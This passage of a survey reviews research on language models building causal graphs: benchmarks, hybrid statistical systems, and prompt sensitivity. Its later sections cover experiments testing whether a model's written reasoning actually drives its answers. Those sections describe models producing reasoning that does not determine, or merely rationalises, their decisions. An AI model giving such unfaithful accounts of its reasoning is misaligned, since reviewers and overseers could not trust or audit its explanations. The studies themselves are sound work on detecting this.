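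Drawing graphs from documents, as PROMETHEUS does, requires a different skill, which is recognising causal claims in text. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on this skill using 12 datasets. The models first had to decide whether a passage stated a causal link, then pick out the cause and the effect. For example, "Smoking damages the lungs" counts as causal, but "The article links coffee to longevity" does not.

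The best average scores were 49.6% for detecting a causal link and 47.1% for extracting it, from different models. The best detector, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored only 2.5% on extraction. On passages with no causal word such as "because", it detected 66% of cases correctly when the passage was a single sentence, but 34% when it was several sentences long. Some smaller models scored between 1% and 5% on detection, far below what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question, so their scores probably also reflect answers in the wrong format. The benchmark doesn't test whether the claims are true.

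### Settling conflicts by argument

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* builds on causal assumption-based argumentation (Causal ABA), which treats every possible arrow as an assumption and uses fixed rules to determine which assumptions attack each other. For example, dizziness → falls and falls → dizziness attack each other because together they would form a loop. An acceptable graph is a set of assumptions that has no internal conflicts and attacks every assumption outside it.

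The system first runs a variant of PC on the data. This produces a list of independence test results, ranked by strength, and a set of links that survived the tests. Separately, a language model gets the names and descriptions of the variables, but no data, and lists required and forbidden directions for the graph. The system collects five answers, keeps only the directions that all five share, and drops any required direction whose link the tests have removed. A solver then looks for a graph that fits everything that remains. If there isn't one, it discards the weakest test result and tries again.

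The paper says that data can overrule the model's claims, but the version it tests allows this only where a test has removed the link. Otherwise, the system treats a unanimous direction as fixed and discards any independence test results that conflict with it. In the coin-toss example, if five outputs from the model all had A and C causing B, which the data rule out, the system would keep those arrows and discard the test results that contradict them. Its developers acknowledge the problem and leave to future work a version that weighs the model's confidence against the combined evidence of several tests.

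To reduce the risk of memorisation, they also built new test graphs. They generated 54 random graphs with 5, 10 or 15 variables, then searched CauseNet, the collection of causal claims from the web, for concepts linked in exactly the same pattern. A scoring rule picked the most coherent match, preferring a set like "virus, fever, fatigue" to one with vague concepts such as "problem". A model may have read every claim in a graph but is very unlikely to have seen the whole graph. They then simulated 5,000 rows of data from each graph.

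The table shows average F1 scores on these graphs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash supplying the directions. The "fixed constraints" column shows scores for the PC variant when it uses the same directions without argumentation.

| Variables | Argumentation, data only | Argumentation, data and model | Fixed constraints, data and model | Model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
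| 15 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The model's directions raised the score by 14 points on the smallest graphs but only 2 on the largest, where the simpler method did slightly better. One reason is that the argumentation system cannot restore a link that an early test wrongly removes, so it cannot use the model's direction for that link even when the direction is correct.

The average also obscures cases in which adding the model's directions made the results worse. When the directions were poor and the statistical evidence was good, the F1 score fell by 0.12 on average. Requiring five matching answers did not prevent this.

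Two features of the test also limit what the scores show about the world. First, another language model wrote the descriptions of the variables after seeing the correct graph, though it was instructed not to state any causal links. The developers call this a best case for information rather than a realistic one. Second, because the data come from the graph, they will support an arrow even if the web page behind it was wrong, so a method could get full marks for recovering a popular misconception.

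### Giving the data a veto

*CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with two causal graphs, one from a statistical method and one from a language model, and keeps the one with the better statistical score. The language model then proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time. The system rejects any proposal that creates a loop or is invalid, such as deleting an arrow that doesn't exist, and accepts the rest only if they improve the score. It also keeps a list of rejected proposals, with the reasons, and shows it to the model so that the model doesn't repeat those proposals.

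The score is the Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is better:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln N

The first term falls as the graph fits the data better. The second term penalizes complexity, where N is the number of rows and k is the number of probabilities needed to describe the graph. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. A fourth cause raises this to 16. With 5,000 rows, ln N is about 8.5, so the 8 added probabilities increase the penalty by 8 × 8.5 = 68, and the system will reject the fourth cause unless the first term falls by more than that.

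This checks the model's output, and can even detect a wrong direction within a Markov equivalence class, because Peng and colleagues also simulated experiments on every variable. Few subjects have that much evidence. Getting it in a care home would require experimentally assigning insomnia, dizziness and falls as well as the pill.

On the Alarm benchmark, the language model Qwen3-32B had an F1 score of 0.34 alone and 0.76 when combined with a statistical method called AVICI. Most of the combined accuracy came from AVICI, whose structural Hamming distance (SHD, a count of edge errors) was 19.4 alone and 17.8 with the model added. Adding the same model to the FCI algorithm slightly increased the SHD, from 30.0 to 31.2. The veto blocks changes that worsen the statistical score, but the changes it allows can still introduce errors.

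The paper's headline gain of 53.8 points in F1 comes from Cancer, a network with five variables and four arrows. The baseline, FCI, had 100% recall and 20% precision there, so its graph had 20 arrows. That is every possible arrow between five variables, counting both directions, so the graph can't be a DAG. The system raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.87, but Qwen3-32B alone had a perfect score.

All four test networks are public, so the model may have memorised them. The published prompt describes the model as an expert in "asia domain knowledge", which reveals the benchmark's name.

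### How much the model should decide

Wu and colleagues propose a strict rule that a language model may help search for a graph but must not determine whether an arrow exists or which way it points. Their system uses a standard statistical score to choose between graphs, while the language model suggests where to start, which changes to try and how to break loops. They report that this system outperforms both traditional methods and other methods that use language models.

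Wu and colleagues also attribute the good results of less restrictive systems to researchers putting the answers into the prompts. When a prompt includes background text stating that a gene causes a disease, the model only has to repeat it. They tested GPT-4 on 14 small networks, using both background text they had carefully edited and unedited text from sources such as Wikipedia. The model made more mistakes with the unedited text, and most of them remained in the final graph even though the system was supposed to use data to correct them. This criticism also applies to the descriptions in the Causal ABA tests, although those didn't state the links outright.

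However, Wu and colleagues don't fully follow their own rule. Before the search begins, their system removes pairs of variables that the model rates as very unlikely to be causally related. The model alone therefore rules out an arrow between them, even if the data would support one. Srivastava and colleagues tested a similar idea. When they ruled out half of the links that their model hadn't proposed, the F1 score fell from 0.63 to 0.50 on the respiratory COVID-19 graph and from 0.62 to 0.55 on the Alzheimer's graph. By contrast, ruling out links that human experts had forbidden raised the score on the Swedish bus data from 0.67 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues' results also come from standard public networks, so the model may be guiding the search towards a graph it has memorized.

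The combination of PC and a language model that did so well on the new graphs goes to the other extreme by making PC keep every link the model proposes, even when a test finds that the two variables are independent. On the Alzheimer's graph, this raised recall from 52% to 78% and precision from 50% to 58%. So the results don't support banning this on accuracy grounds, at least for these graphs. But a reviewer would still need to know which arrows the data could not have removed. CauScientist's list of rejected proposals would help if the system saved it, but the system clears the list every time it accepts a change.

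### Scores and the model's reasoning

A good benchmark score is evidence that a model's world graphs will be accurate on similar subjects, if the answer key is sound and the model hadn't memorised it. Benchmarks score only the arrows, so they provide no evidence about reasoning graphs. For example, Tench and Demeester ask gpt-5-nano to write a short causal analysis and then choose A or B. Their accuracy figures count only the letter, so a nonsensical analysis followed by the right letter would get full marks.

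The memorisation studies reveal more about the model's reasoning because they investigate where its answers come from. The experiments with nonsense words show that repetition in training can produce a correct answer about a "blaonge", but not what the model relied on when it answered a particular question about a sleeping pill. One model might recall the Asia network from a textbook while another worked out each arrow from what it knows about lungs, and both would draw the same graph and get the same score.

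## How the way of asking changes the graph

A benchmark score comes from one way of asking. With another verb or another order of variables, the same model might draw a different graph and get a different score. Elicitation, which means getting causal judgements out of a model by asking it questions, is therefore a kind of measurement, and its errors can be random or consistent. Repeating the measurement reveals random errors but not consistent ones, just as repeated weighing won't reveal that a scale always shows three kilos too much.

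### Verbs, authorities and word order

Long, Schuster and Piché (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on four small medical graphs. For every ordered pair of variables, they compared GPT-3's scores for a statement that the arrow exists and a statement that it doesn't, and counted the higher-scoring statement as its answer. Opening the prompt with "According to medical doctors" raised accuracy on a graph about alcohol from 33% to 83%, but lowered it on a graph about diabetes from 67% to 33%. On a graph about obesity, accuracy was 75% with "increases risk" and 42% with "increases likelihood", two phrases that few readers would distinguish.

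These graphs are small. Four variables allow 12 arrows, so one changed answer moves the score by about 8 points, and a program that denied every arrow in a four-arrow graph would score 67%. The alcohol graph also scored 33% in one test and 50% in another with what appears to be the same wording. The results show that GPT-3's answers changed with the wording, but not which wording is best.

Newer models remain sensitive to word order. Wu and colleagues rewrote texts so that the effect came before the cause, and some models became much less accurate, especially when the text only implied the causal link. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) compared yes-or-no answers to pairs of prompts that differed in order, and found that the answers often disagreed, even for models built for reasoning. This is probably because writers usually mention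 causes before effects, so a model can often get the direction right from the order alone.

### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, tested this shortcut with whole stories. They started with chains of events, such as

art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser

and had a language model write one sentence for each arrow. The forward version of a story starts with the exhibition. The reversed version starts with the fundraiser, explains that the wine tasting made it possible, and only then mentions the exhibition. Both versions state every link outright. The researchers produced about 2,500 stories with 4 to 20 events each, then asked questions such as whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser. Graduate students who read a sample of the stories reconstructed the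 whole chain about 98% of the time.

GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reversed ones, especially long ones. Chain of thought and worked examples in the prompt made little difference. But when GPT-4o first wrote out the whole causal chain and a program read the answers off it, accuracy on reversed stories rose by about 50% and matched accuracy on forward stories. The improvement vanished when GPT-4o instead answered from a prompt containing both the story and the extracted chain.

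Another set of stories contradicted what GPT-4o had learned in training. In one, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her happier, and her happiness helps her think more clearly. For a more realistic test, Yamin and colleagues took chains from CauseNet, the collection of causal claims from the web. They used 100 stories with links that GPT-4o had labelled atypical and 100 without such links, all told forwards. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for some stories, and others used sentences from the web. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

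| Stories | Direct question | Chain of thought | Extracted graph only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by GPT-4o, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The questions asked what was true "according to the hypothetical narrative", so GPT-4o had clear notice to set its own knowledge aside.

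Yamin and colleagues suggest that extracting a graph makes the model pay attention to the whole story. The prompt format may also have helped, because it required a single chain containing every event, which links every pair. GPT-4o could still get the order wrong, but it could no longer leave two events unconnected, which is the mistake its stored knowledge would tend to cause. Extracting a graph brought no clear improvement in stories with forks and colliders, where a single chain is the wrong shape.

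The format can't explain why the gain disappeared when GPT-4o had both the graph and the story. That prompt stated that each event in the list caused all the later ones, so GPT-4o could have read the answer from the list. It had a largely correct graph of the story and still gave answers that didn't follow from it. This is evidence that a model can also produce an accurate reasoning graph and then answer without using it.

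GPT-5 Thinking, a later model that reasons at length before answering, did equally well on forward and reversed stories and handled conflicts much better. Current models probably do at least as well on stories this simple.

Whether a model should use stored knowledge depends on the purpose of the graph. For a world graph, stored knowledge may help by making the model less likely to accept a claim that sleep loss sharpens the mind. But a system like PROMETHEUS, which extracts causal claims from research papers, has to record what each paper found, and stored knowledge is most likely to override surprising findings.

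### The answers a prompt allows

Many prompts restrict the possible answers more openly. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) describes a common form of the pairwise question, which offers three options: A changes B, B changes A, or there is no causal relationship. A model with no basis for an answer still has to pick one, and even "no causal relationship" adds a claim to the graph.

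Verma and colleagues add "do not know" to these options. The template in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) offers "Undecided" but not "no causal relationship". It also requires a line of reasoning for one direction and a line against the other before the final choice, so a model that follows the format must argue for an arrow before it can choose "Undecided".

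Models may also affirm causal links too readily. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. They told the model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The median rating was 75.7 from GPT-4o mini, 50 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all old models now. Gemini rated the treatment 0 in 20.5% of cases, Claude did so in 4.6% and GPT-4o mini never did.

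Zero is a strict standard, because a drug could still help a little even if the recovery rates match. If 50 of 100 patients take a drug and 40% recover in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points. Some lists also concerned drugs that do work, such as paracetamol for fever, but ratings were no lower for invented treatments such as "Glimber medicine", so knowledge of real drugs can't fully explain the ratings. A more serious problem is that no list showed a treatment working, so the test can't distinguish a model that answers 50 whenever it is unsure from one that infers an effect from every list.

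### Causes that nobody mentioned

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) found that most language models made two human mistakes about causes to a lesser degree than students did, although models trained on human writing might be expected to copy them. They gave more than 20 models the same 11 causal judgement tasks that 48 university students had done in an earlier experiment. Each task described two independent causes of one effect. The students tended to treat the causes as related. Once they knew that one cause was present, they also reduced their estimate of the other by less than they should have.

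They differed from the students in another way, which matters more for graphs. Suppose a prompt says that a sleeping pill and a slippery floor can each cause falls, then reports that a resident who didn't take the pill has fallen. If nothing else causes falls, the floor must have been slippery. Now suppose that half of all floors are slippery, that a slippery floor causes a fall 90% of the time, and that unmentioned causes produce one 20% of the time. The chance of a fall is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.92 on a slippery floor and 0.20 on a dry one, so the probability that the floor was slippery is

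0.92 / (0.92 + 0.20) = 0.82

Dettki and colleagues fitted this kind of formula to each model's answers. Most models gave less weight to unmentioned causes than the students did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost as if the listed causes were the only ones. This is an advantage if the list is complete, but if it leaves out insomnia, a model that considers only the listed causes is less likely to reveal the omission. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt, such as a remark about interest rates, also distorted many models' judgements, though chain of thought largely corrected this.

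Models do seem to share another human weakness. In the "blicket detector" task, participants put objects on a machine and work out which ones switch it on. Adults find it harder to discover that both of two objects are needed than that either one is enough. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in language models. Some of the models came close to human accuracy but often chose less informative tests. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which agents based on language models reliably found "either" rules and failed on "both" rules. An ordinary causal graph would not show this mistake, because the two rules produce the same two arrows.

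### Why even a perfect expert can give the wrong graph

Whoever writes the prompt usually decides which variables the graph can contain, and so which links count as direct. In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) show that asking about two variables at a time can produce a wrong graph even from an expert who knows everything. Asked only about smoking and respiratory disease, the expert would correctly say that smoking causes the disease. But if the graph also includes lung damage, and smoking causes the disease only through that damage, a direct arrow from smoking to the disease is wrong.

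Pairwise questions produce an arrow from each variable to everything it affects, directly or indirectly, but the graph should have arrows only to its direct effects. In a chain of ten variables, an expert who answered every question correctly would produce 45 arrows, 36 more than the 9 that belong in the graph.

Language models can also contradict themselves, because each question is asked separately. A model can answer that the pill causes dizziness, that dizziness causes falls, and that falls cause people to take the pill. Each answer may sound reasonable, but together they form a loop, which a DAG can't contain.

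Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking about three variables at a time and instructing the model to avoid loops among them. In a ten-variable graph, every pair appears in eight triplets, so the system can take a vote on each pair. This requires 120 questions, compared with 45 when asking about each pair once. Small models such as Llama-3 8B outperformed GPT-4 when they were asked about triplets and GPT-4 was asked about pairs. But loops can still form when the system combines the votes, and another team's reimplementation often produced them.

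They also suggest asking only for a causal order, which is a list in which every cause comes before its effects. The order doesn't depend on which links are direct, and it is enough for some important calculations. If there are no hidden common causes, an analyst can estimate the pill's effect by adjusting for everything that comes before the pill in the list, such as insomnia. But an order gives a reviewer fewer claims to dispute. Listing the pill before falls would be acceptable even if the pill had no effect on falls.

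### Asking again and comparing the answers

The simplest remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and keep only the answers that agree. If a model always picks the first-named variable as the cause, it will answer that the pill causes dizziness in one order and that dizziness causes the pill in the other, so the system discards both answers. The check also catches a model that answers yes to every question, but it can't catch a mistake that the model learned from its training text and repeats in both orders. Repeating an identical question and checking that the answers agree is a weaker test. In the Causal ABA tests, wrong directions still made some graphs worse even when all five answers had to give the same direction.

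In *Discovery of Maximally Consistent Causal Orders with Large Language Models*, Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad (2024) ask a model several times whether X causes Y, using different verbs such as "cause", "provoke" and "affect". If the model answers "true" to m of n versions, the consistency score for that direction is m/n. They score the opposite direction separately and prefer the direction with the higher score.

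Suppose ten verbs give these invented scores:

| Preferred direction | Score | Score of the opposite direction | Cost of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| pill → dizziness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| dizziness → falls | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| falls → pill | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The preferred directions form a loop. Reversing the last one reduces consistency the least and gives the order pill, dizziness, falls. If several orders tie for the highest total, the system returns them all, so a reviewer can see where the answers don't determine the order.

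On 14 published graphs with 3 to 25 variables, this method did as well as or better than every competitor. In four cases it returned a single order, and that order was correct. The scoring favoured it somewhat, because the researchers left out any variable their method couldn't place and counted a loop in a competitor's output as a total failure. They also acknowledge that they can't guarantee a consistent answer is accurate.

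### Merging many graphs

Other systems collect many graphs and combine them. In *From Language to Causality*, Marosi, Váradi and Antal prompt models for causal chains, merge events with similar wording and join the chains into one network. A similarity threshold determines which events are merged. If it is too strict, "global warming" and "climate change" remain separate variables, and if it is too loose, "greenhouse gases" and "climate change" become one.

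When two chains contain opposite arrows, the system compares how probable the model finds each effect as a continuation of its cause. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of each word or part of a word, which penalises long phrases. A one-word effect with probability 0.1 scores −2.3, while a five-word effect scores −3.5 even if the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. The system would therefore choose the arrow pointing to the shorter phrase, whether or not that arrow is causally correct. If the scores are close, it sensibly flags the arrow for a person to review. Marosi and colleagues tested models of different sizes on 50 topics and found that larger models generally produced more arrows, but they did not measure whether the arrows were true.

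In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) took pairs of events from online discussions of climate change and had up to nine models fill in the steps between them. Combining the models' graphs created more loops. To check some of the arrows, the researchers built a database of 1,560 causal pairs from reports by the UN's climate panel.

On pairs from the social network X, one model's graphs contained 5,606 causal links. Only 23 could be checked against the database, and all 23 were correct. The graphs pooled from nine models contained 76,812 links, of which 545 (less than 1%) could be checked, and 95% of those were correct. Twenty-three links are too few to show that pooling made the graphs worse, but there is no sign that it made them better. The accuracy figures cover only the direction of links. A link counted as wrong if the database had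 a path the other way, while a link between two unrelated events counted as "not verifiable".

### A second model as reviewer

In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich, 2025), one model proposes causal links and another reviews them. With GPT-4o and Claude in these roles on a dataset about sleep and health, the reviewer confirmed 10 of the 12 proposed links. We can't tell from this whether the reviewer is accurate, because nobody knows how many of the 12 were true. A better test would be to add some false links and count how many the reviewer rejects.

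The reviewer did help by suggesting influences missing from the data, including depression, income and control over work schedules. The final graph hid another of the models' findings, that stress and sleep duration affect each other. This is plausible, but a DAG doesn't allow arrows both ways, so the researchers showed only the more likely direction.

### Ten votes and one mistake

Lin and colleagues want to pool causal knowledge from many contributors, possibly including language models that simulate experts. They cite a network of 394 variables that researchers built from the judgements of about 100 participants. Pooling is meant to cancel out individual errors, but this requires diverse and independent judgements.

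Suppose ten independent judges each have a 70% chance of getting the direction of an arrow right. A majority vote then gives the right direction 85% of the time, a tie 10% of the time, and the wrong direction 5% of the time. All ten judges would be wrong about six times in a million.

Suppose that ten simulated experts all repeat the answer one model learned from its training text, and that this answer is right 70% of the time. Each expert is as accurate as one of the independent judges, but they always vote the same way, so the vote is still wrong 30% of the time. Labelling the experts "geriatrician", "nurse" and "pharmacist" won't help if they all repeat the same mistake.

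Real models probably fall somewhere in between. If a widespread misconception makes all ten answers wrong for 20% of arrows, and each answer for the rest is independently right 87.5% of the time, each expert is still 70% accurate overall. All ten will be right for 0.8 × 0.875¹⁰ = 21% of arrows and wrong for 20%, so a unanimous vote is wrong almost half the time, while an 8–2 vote is almost certain to be right. In this example, a reviewer who trusted the unanimous arrows and checked only the disputed ones would miss nearly all the errors.

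### Stability as a condition for an audit

Merging can improve a world graph when errors are independent, but it can make a reasoning graph worse. The doctor who asks about the sleeping pill gets an answer to one wording, and a graph averaged over fifty wordings may describe none of the fifty answers. If the model's answer is yes when the doctor sounds worried and no otherwise, averaging removes the dependence on tone that an auditor needs to find.

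A system could report how often each arrow appeared and which wordings, orders and models produced it. An audit needs arrows that stay the same when the question is reworded, because a reviewer has nothing definite to check if an arrow reverses when someone swaps two words. But even the most stable arrows may reflect popular misconceptions, so reviewers also need to check them against evidence from outside the model.

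## Experiments that edit the reasoning and watch the answer

An arrow can appear in the graph however the question is worded, even if the model didn't use it to reach the answer. The direct test is to change the written reasoning, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes. Such experiments test reasoning graphs, but they provide no evidence about whether the arrows are true of the world.

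### Changing one item on a checklist

Somov and colleagues tested models that fill in a fixed structure, such as a checklist, before giving a decision. They chose four tasks in which a simple rule turns the structure into the decision, so every edit has exactly one correct consequence:

- In RiceChem, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against six to eight true-or-false rubric items, and the grade is the number of true items.
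- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and those answers determine whether the claim is supported or refuted.
- In TabFact, it writes a query that checks a statement against a table.
- In CRUXEval, it traces a short Python program line by line, then gives the program's output.

An ordinary causal graph has no such rule. If someone deletes the arrow from dizziness to falls, the right answer to whether the pill causes falls may still be yes, because the pill could also cause them through poor coordination. The same test would work on an induced graph only if the system specifies in advance how the graph determines the answer, as Causal-Audit does by multiplying signs along paths.

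In one RiceChem question, students explain why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, marked seven of the eight checklist items true for one student's answer and gave it a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one item from true to false and inserted the edited checklist as if the model had written it. The model continued with a grade of 6, the correct grade for the edited checklist.

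That edit put an error into a correct checklist. Somov and colleagues also replaced wrong structures with correct ones. For another student, the same model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. Only two items should have been true, and when given the correct checklist, the model gave a grade of 2.

Let C(m) be the decision that the rule derives from structure m. The model writes m and decides y. After an edit turns m into m*, it decides y*. The two scores are

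consistency = share of cases in which y = C(m)

strong faithfulness = share of cases in which y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)

The first student's case passes both, but the second fails both even though the model followed the correction. The model's original grade of 6 didn't match its own four true items. A gap between the scores means some answers agreed with the structure until it changed.

### How often the answer follows

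The researchers tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode. In each pair of figures, the first is consistency and the second is strong faithfulness.

| Task | Average of 12 models | Largest model (Qwen3-235B) |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | 0.63 → 0.46 | 0.83 → 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 0.70 → 0.46 | 0.45 → 0.10 |
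| TabFact (tables) | 0.29 → 0.22 | 0.66 → 0.56 |
| CRUXEval (code) | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.74 → 0.16 |

For fact-checking, Somov and colleagues give averages of 0.72 and 0.49, which match the eleven smaller models without the largest.

On code, the largest model's answers matched its traces more often than any other model's, but they followed an edit to the trace in only about a fifth of those cases. One example program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace should record an intermediate value of 4, and the output is 8. If an edit changes the 4 to a 7, the trace implies 14, but a model that can run such a short program without the trace may still answer 8, the correct output. A low rate of following edits therefore means that the trace doesn't determine the answer, not that the model is bad at the task. Someone who edits the trace can't count on changing the answer.

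In fact-checking, models can also reach a verdict without using the checklist. They judged 82% of claims correctly on average without one, compared with about 60% when they had to fill one in. In grading, where the total is hard to reach without counting items, the gaps for the strongest models were much smaller.

Models tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, so a doctor's correction to a diagnostic checklist may not change the model's answer. But corrections are possible only where the model got the structure wrong, and those cases are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

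These experiments require inserting text into the model's own output, which most providers of closed models don't allow. None of the studies in this section tests the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why a bypass defeats the front-door criterion

Somov and colleagues base their design on Pearl's front-door criterion, a set of conditions for calculating the effect of X on Y without an experiment, even when something hidden influences both. It relies on a mediator M. All of X's effect on Y must pass through M, nothing hidden may influence both X and M, and holding X fixed must remove any other source of association between M and Y. Then

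P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × [Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) × P(x′)]

The part in square brackets is the effect of M on Y, averaged over the values of X. The rest of the formula weights it by how X changes M.

In these experiments, X is the question, M the checklist and Y the decision. Suppose a model fills in the checklist but bases its decision only on the question. Once we know the question, the checklist adds no information about the decision, so P(y | m, x′) is simply P(y | x′). The part in brackets becomes P(y), whatever the checklist contains. The formula therefore gives the same result for every question, implying that the question has no effect on the decision, when in fact it determines the decision completely. The formula fails because some of the effect bypasses the mediator.

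The researchers set the checklist by hand and hold the question fixed, so they can measure the checklist's effect without the criterion, whether or not there is a bypass. But the diagram question → graph → answer is correct only if there is no bypass, and a system's designers can't establish that by drawing it. GPT-4o had a bypass in the story experiments by Yamin and colleagues, where its answers contradicted the causal chain in its prompt.

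### Tools, instructions and training

One remedy is for the model to pass its structure to a program, which applies the rule and returns the decision. In a second experiment, which tested this with eight models, the gap between the scores fell below 0.03 in most cases. Qwen-3 8B's gap on fact-checking fell to 0.03 or less, from either 0.41 or 0.63 (the paper gives both figures). Two small models still had gaps of 0.26 and 0.18 on grading, apparently because they struggled to copy the checklist into the required format.

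Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty applying the rule, though for code they blame models that bypassed the trace. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the tool applies the rule correctly and isn't given the question, which removes both problems at once.

The tool makes the answer depend on the structure, and models trained to write executable causal graphs divide the work in the same way. But average accuracy fell with the tool, from 49% to 28% on tables and from 40% to 30% on code, because a mistake in the structure, or in copying it, now carries through to the answer.

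The researchers also tried stronger instructions, which warned the model that someone might have altered the structure and told it to give the structure priority. One version called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Some of the benefits were large, although Somov and colleagues describe them as limited. On fact-checking, the strongest wording raised strong faithfulness from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen-3 8B. It made almost no difference to the largest model on code, and that model's fact-checking accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Because there are only two possible verdicts, an accuracy of zero probably means the model answered in the wrong format. Formatting errors may also explain some of its poor fact-checking score in the table.

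Finally, they trained two models on pairs of responses, rewarding the one that followed an edited structure over a "stubborn" one that kept the original decision. This raised Qwen-3 8B's strong faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.73 on grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on code. On fact-checking, the model's strong faithfulness slipped from 0.31 to 0.29 even though its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its consistency from 0.72 to 0.93, so someone who checked only the answers and checklists would have missed the decline.

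### Four patterns of dependence

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, used edits to draw a small graph linking instruction, reasoning and answer. They replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning text and checked whether accuracy fell. Separately, they kept the reasoning but added a misleading hint to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. The two results together determine the structure of the graph.

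| Pattern | Random reasoning lowers accuracy | Hint lowers accuracy | Interpretation by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | yes | no | The model reasons its way to the answer. |
| Common cause | no | yes | The reasoning explains an answer the model already has. |
| Full connection | yes | yes | The model does some of both. |
| Isolation | no | no | The model has memorised the answer. |

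Across six tasks, GPT-4 showed the chain pattern on two, common cause on one and isolation on three. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long draft of its thinking before its visible reasoning, showed the chain pattern on five of the six. The next table gives accuracy on three of the tasks, including FOLIO, a set of logic problems. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model and task | No edit | Random reasoning | Misleading hint | Pattern |
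|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82.6%* | common cause |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0%* | 84.8% | chain |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 68.6% | 63.7% | 67.1% | isolation |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6% | 27.8%* | 97.8%* | full connection |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0% | 65.2%* | 98.2% | chain |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | 79.9% | 63.7%* | 79.4% | chain |

GPT-4's two arithmetic results make sense together. It could apparently add nine-digit numbers without written steps but could not multiply three-digit numbers without them.

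A missing asterisk doesn't show that an arrow is absent. Random reasoning lowered GPT-4's score on FOLIO by a net 10 correct answers out of 204, which counts as no arrow, even though the hint lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on addition by a net 9 out of 500, which counts as an arrow. The significance test uses only the questions whose result changed and measures whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. If DeepSeek-R1 lost nine answers and gained none, such a one-sided result would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. If GPT-4 lost 20 and gained 10, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. With 2,000 questions, an effect of the same size would be significant, and GPT-4's pattern on FOLIO would change from isolation to chain even though GPT-4 itself hadn't changed.

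The labels also suggest more than the tests show. With random reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 still got 65% of the multiplications right, so the visible reasoning can't have been its only way to reach the answer. The chain pattern means only that one kind of hint had no detectable effect. "Isolation" doesn't show memorisation either, because a model may work out an easy answer from the question while writing the answer.

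This matters for the paper's main conclusion, that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers gives models better causal structure. Across the tasks, ordinary models showed the chain pattern 30% of the time and reasoning models 63%. In a controlled test, this kind of training increased the number of tasks on which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the chain from one to four, out of six. But the average effect of the model's reasoning on its answers fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7% of the largest possible effect. The hint's average effect fell from 7.5% to 5.5%, though on addition it rose from 7.2% to 20.4%. One of the new chains appeared because the hint's effect on a logic test fell from 3.1%, which was barely statistically significant, to 1.9%, which was not significant. The training probably made the model harder to mislead on some tasks, but counting patterns exaggerates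 the change.

### How a model can learn to skip its own steps

To see where this behaviour might come from, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small language models on sums with one written step:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

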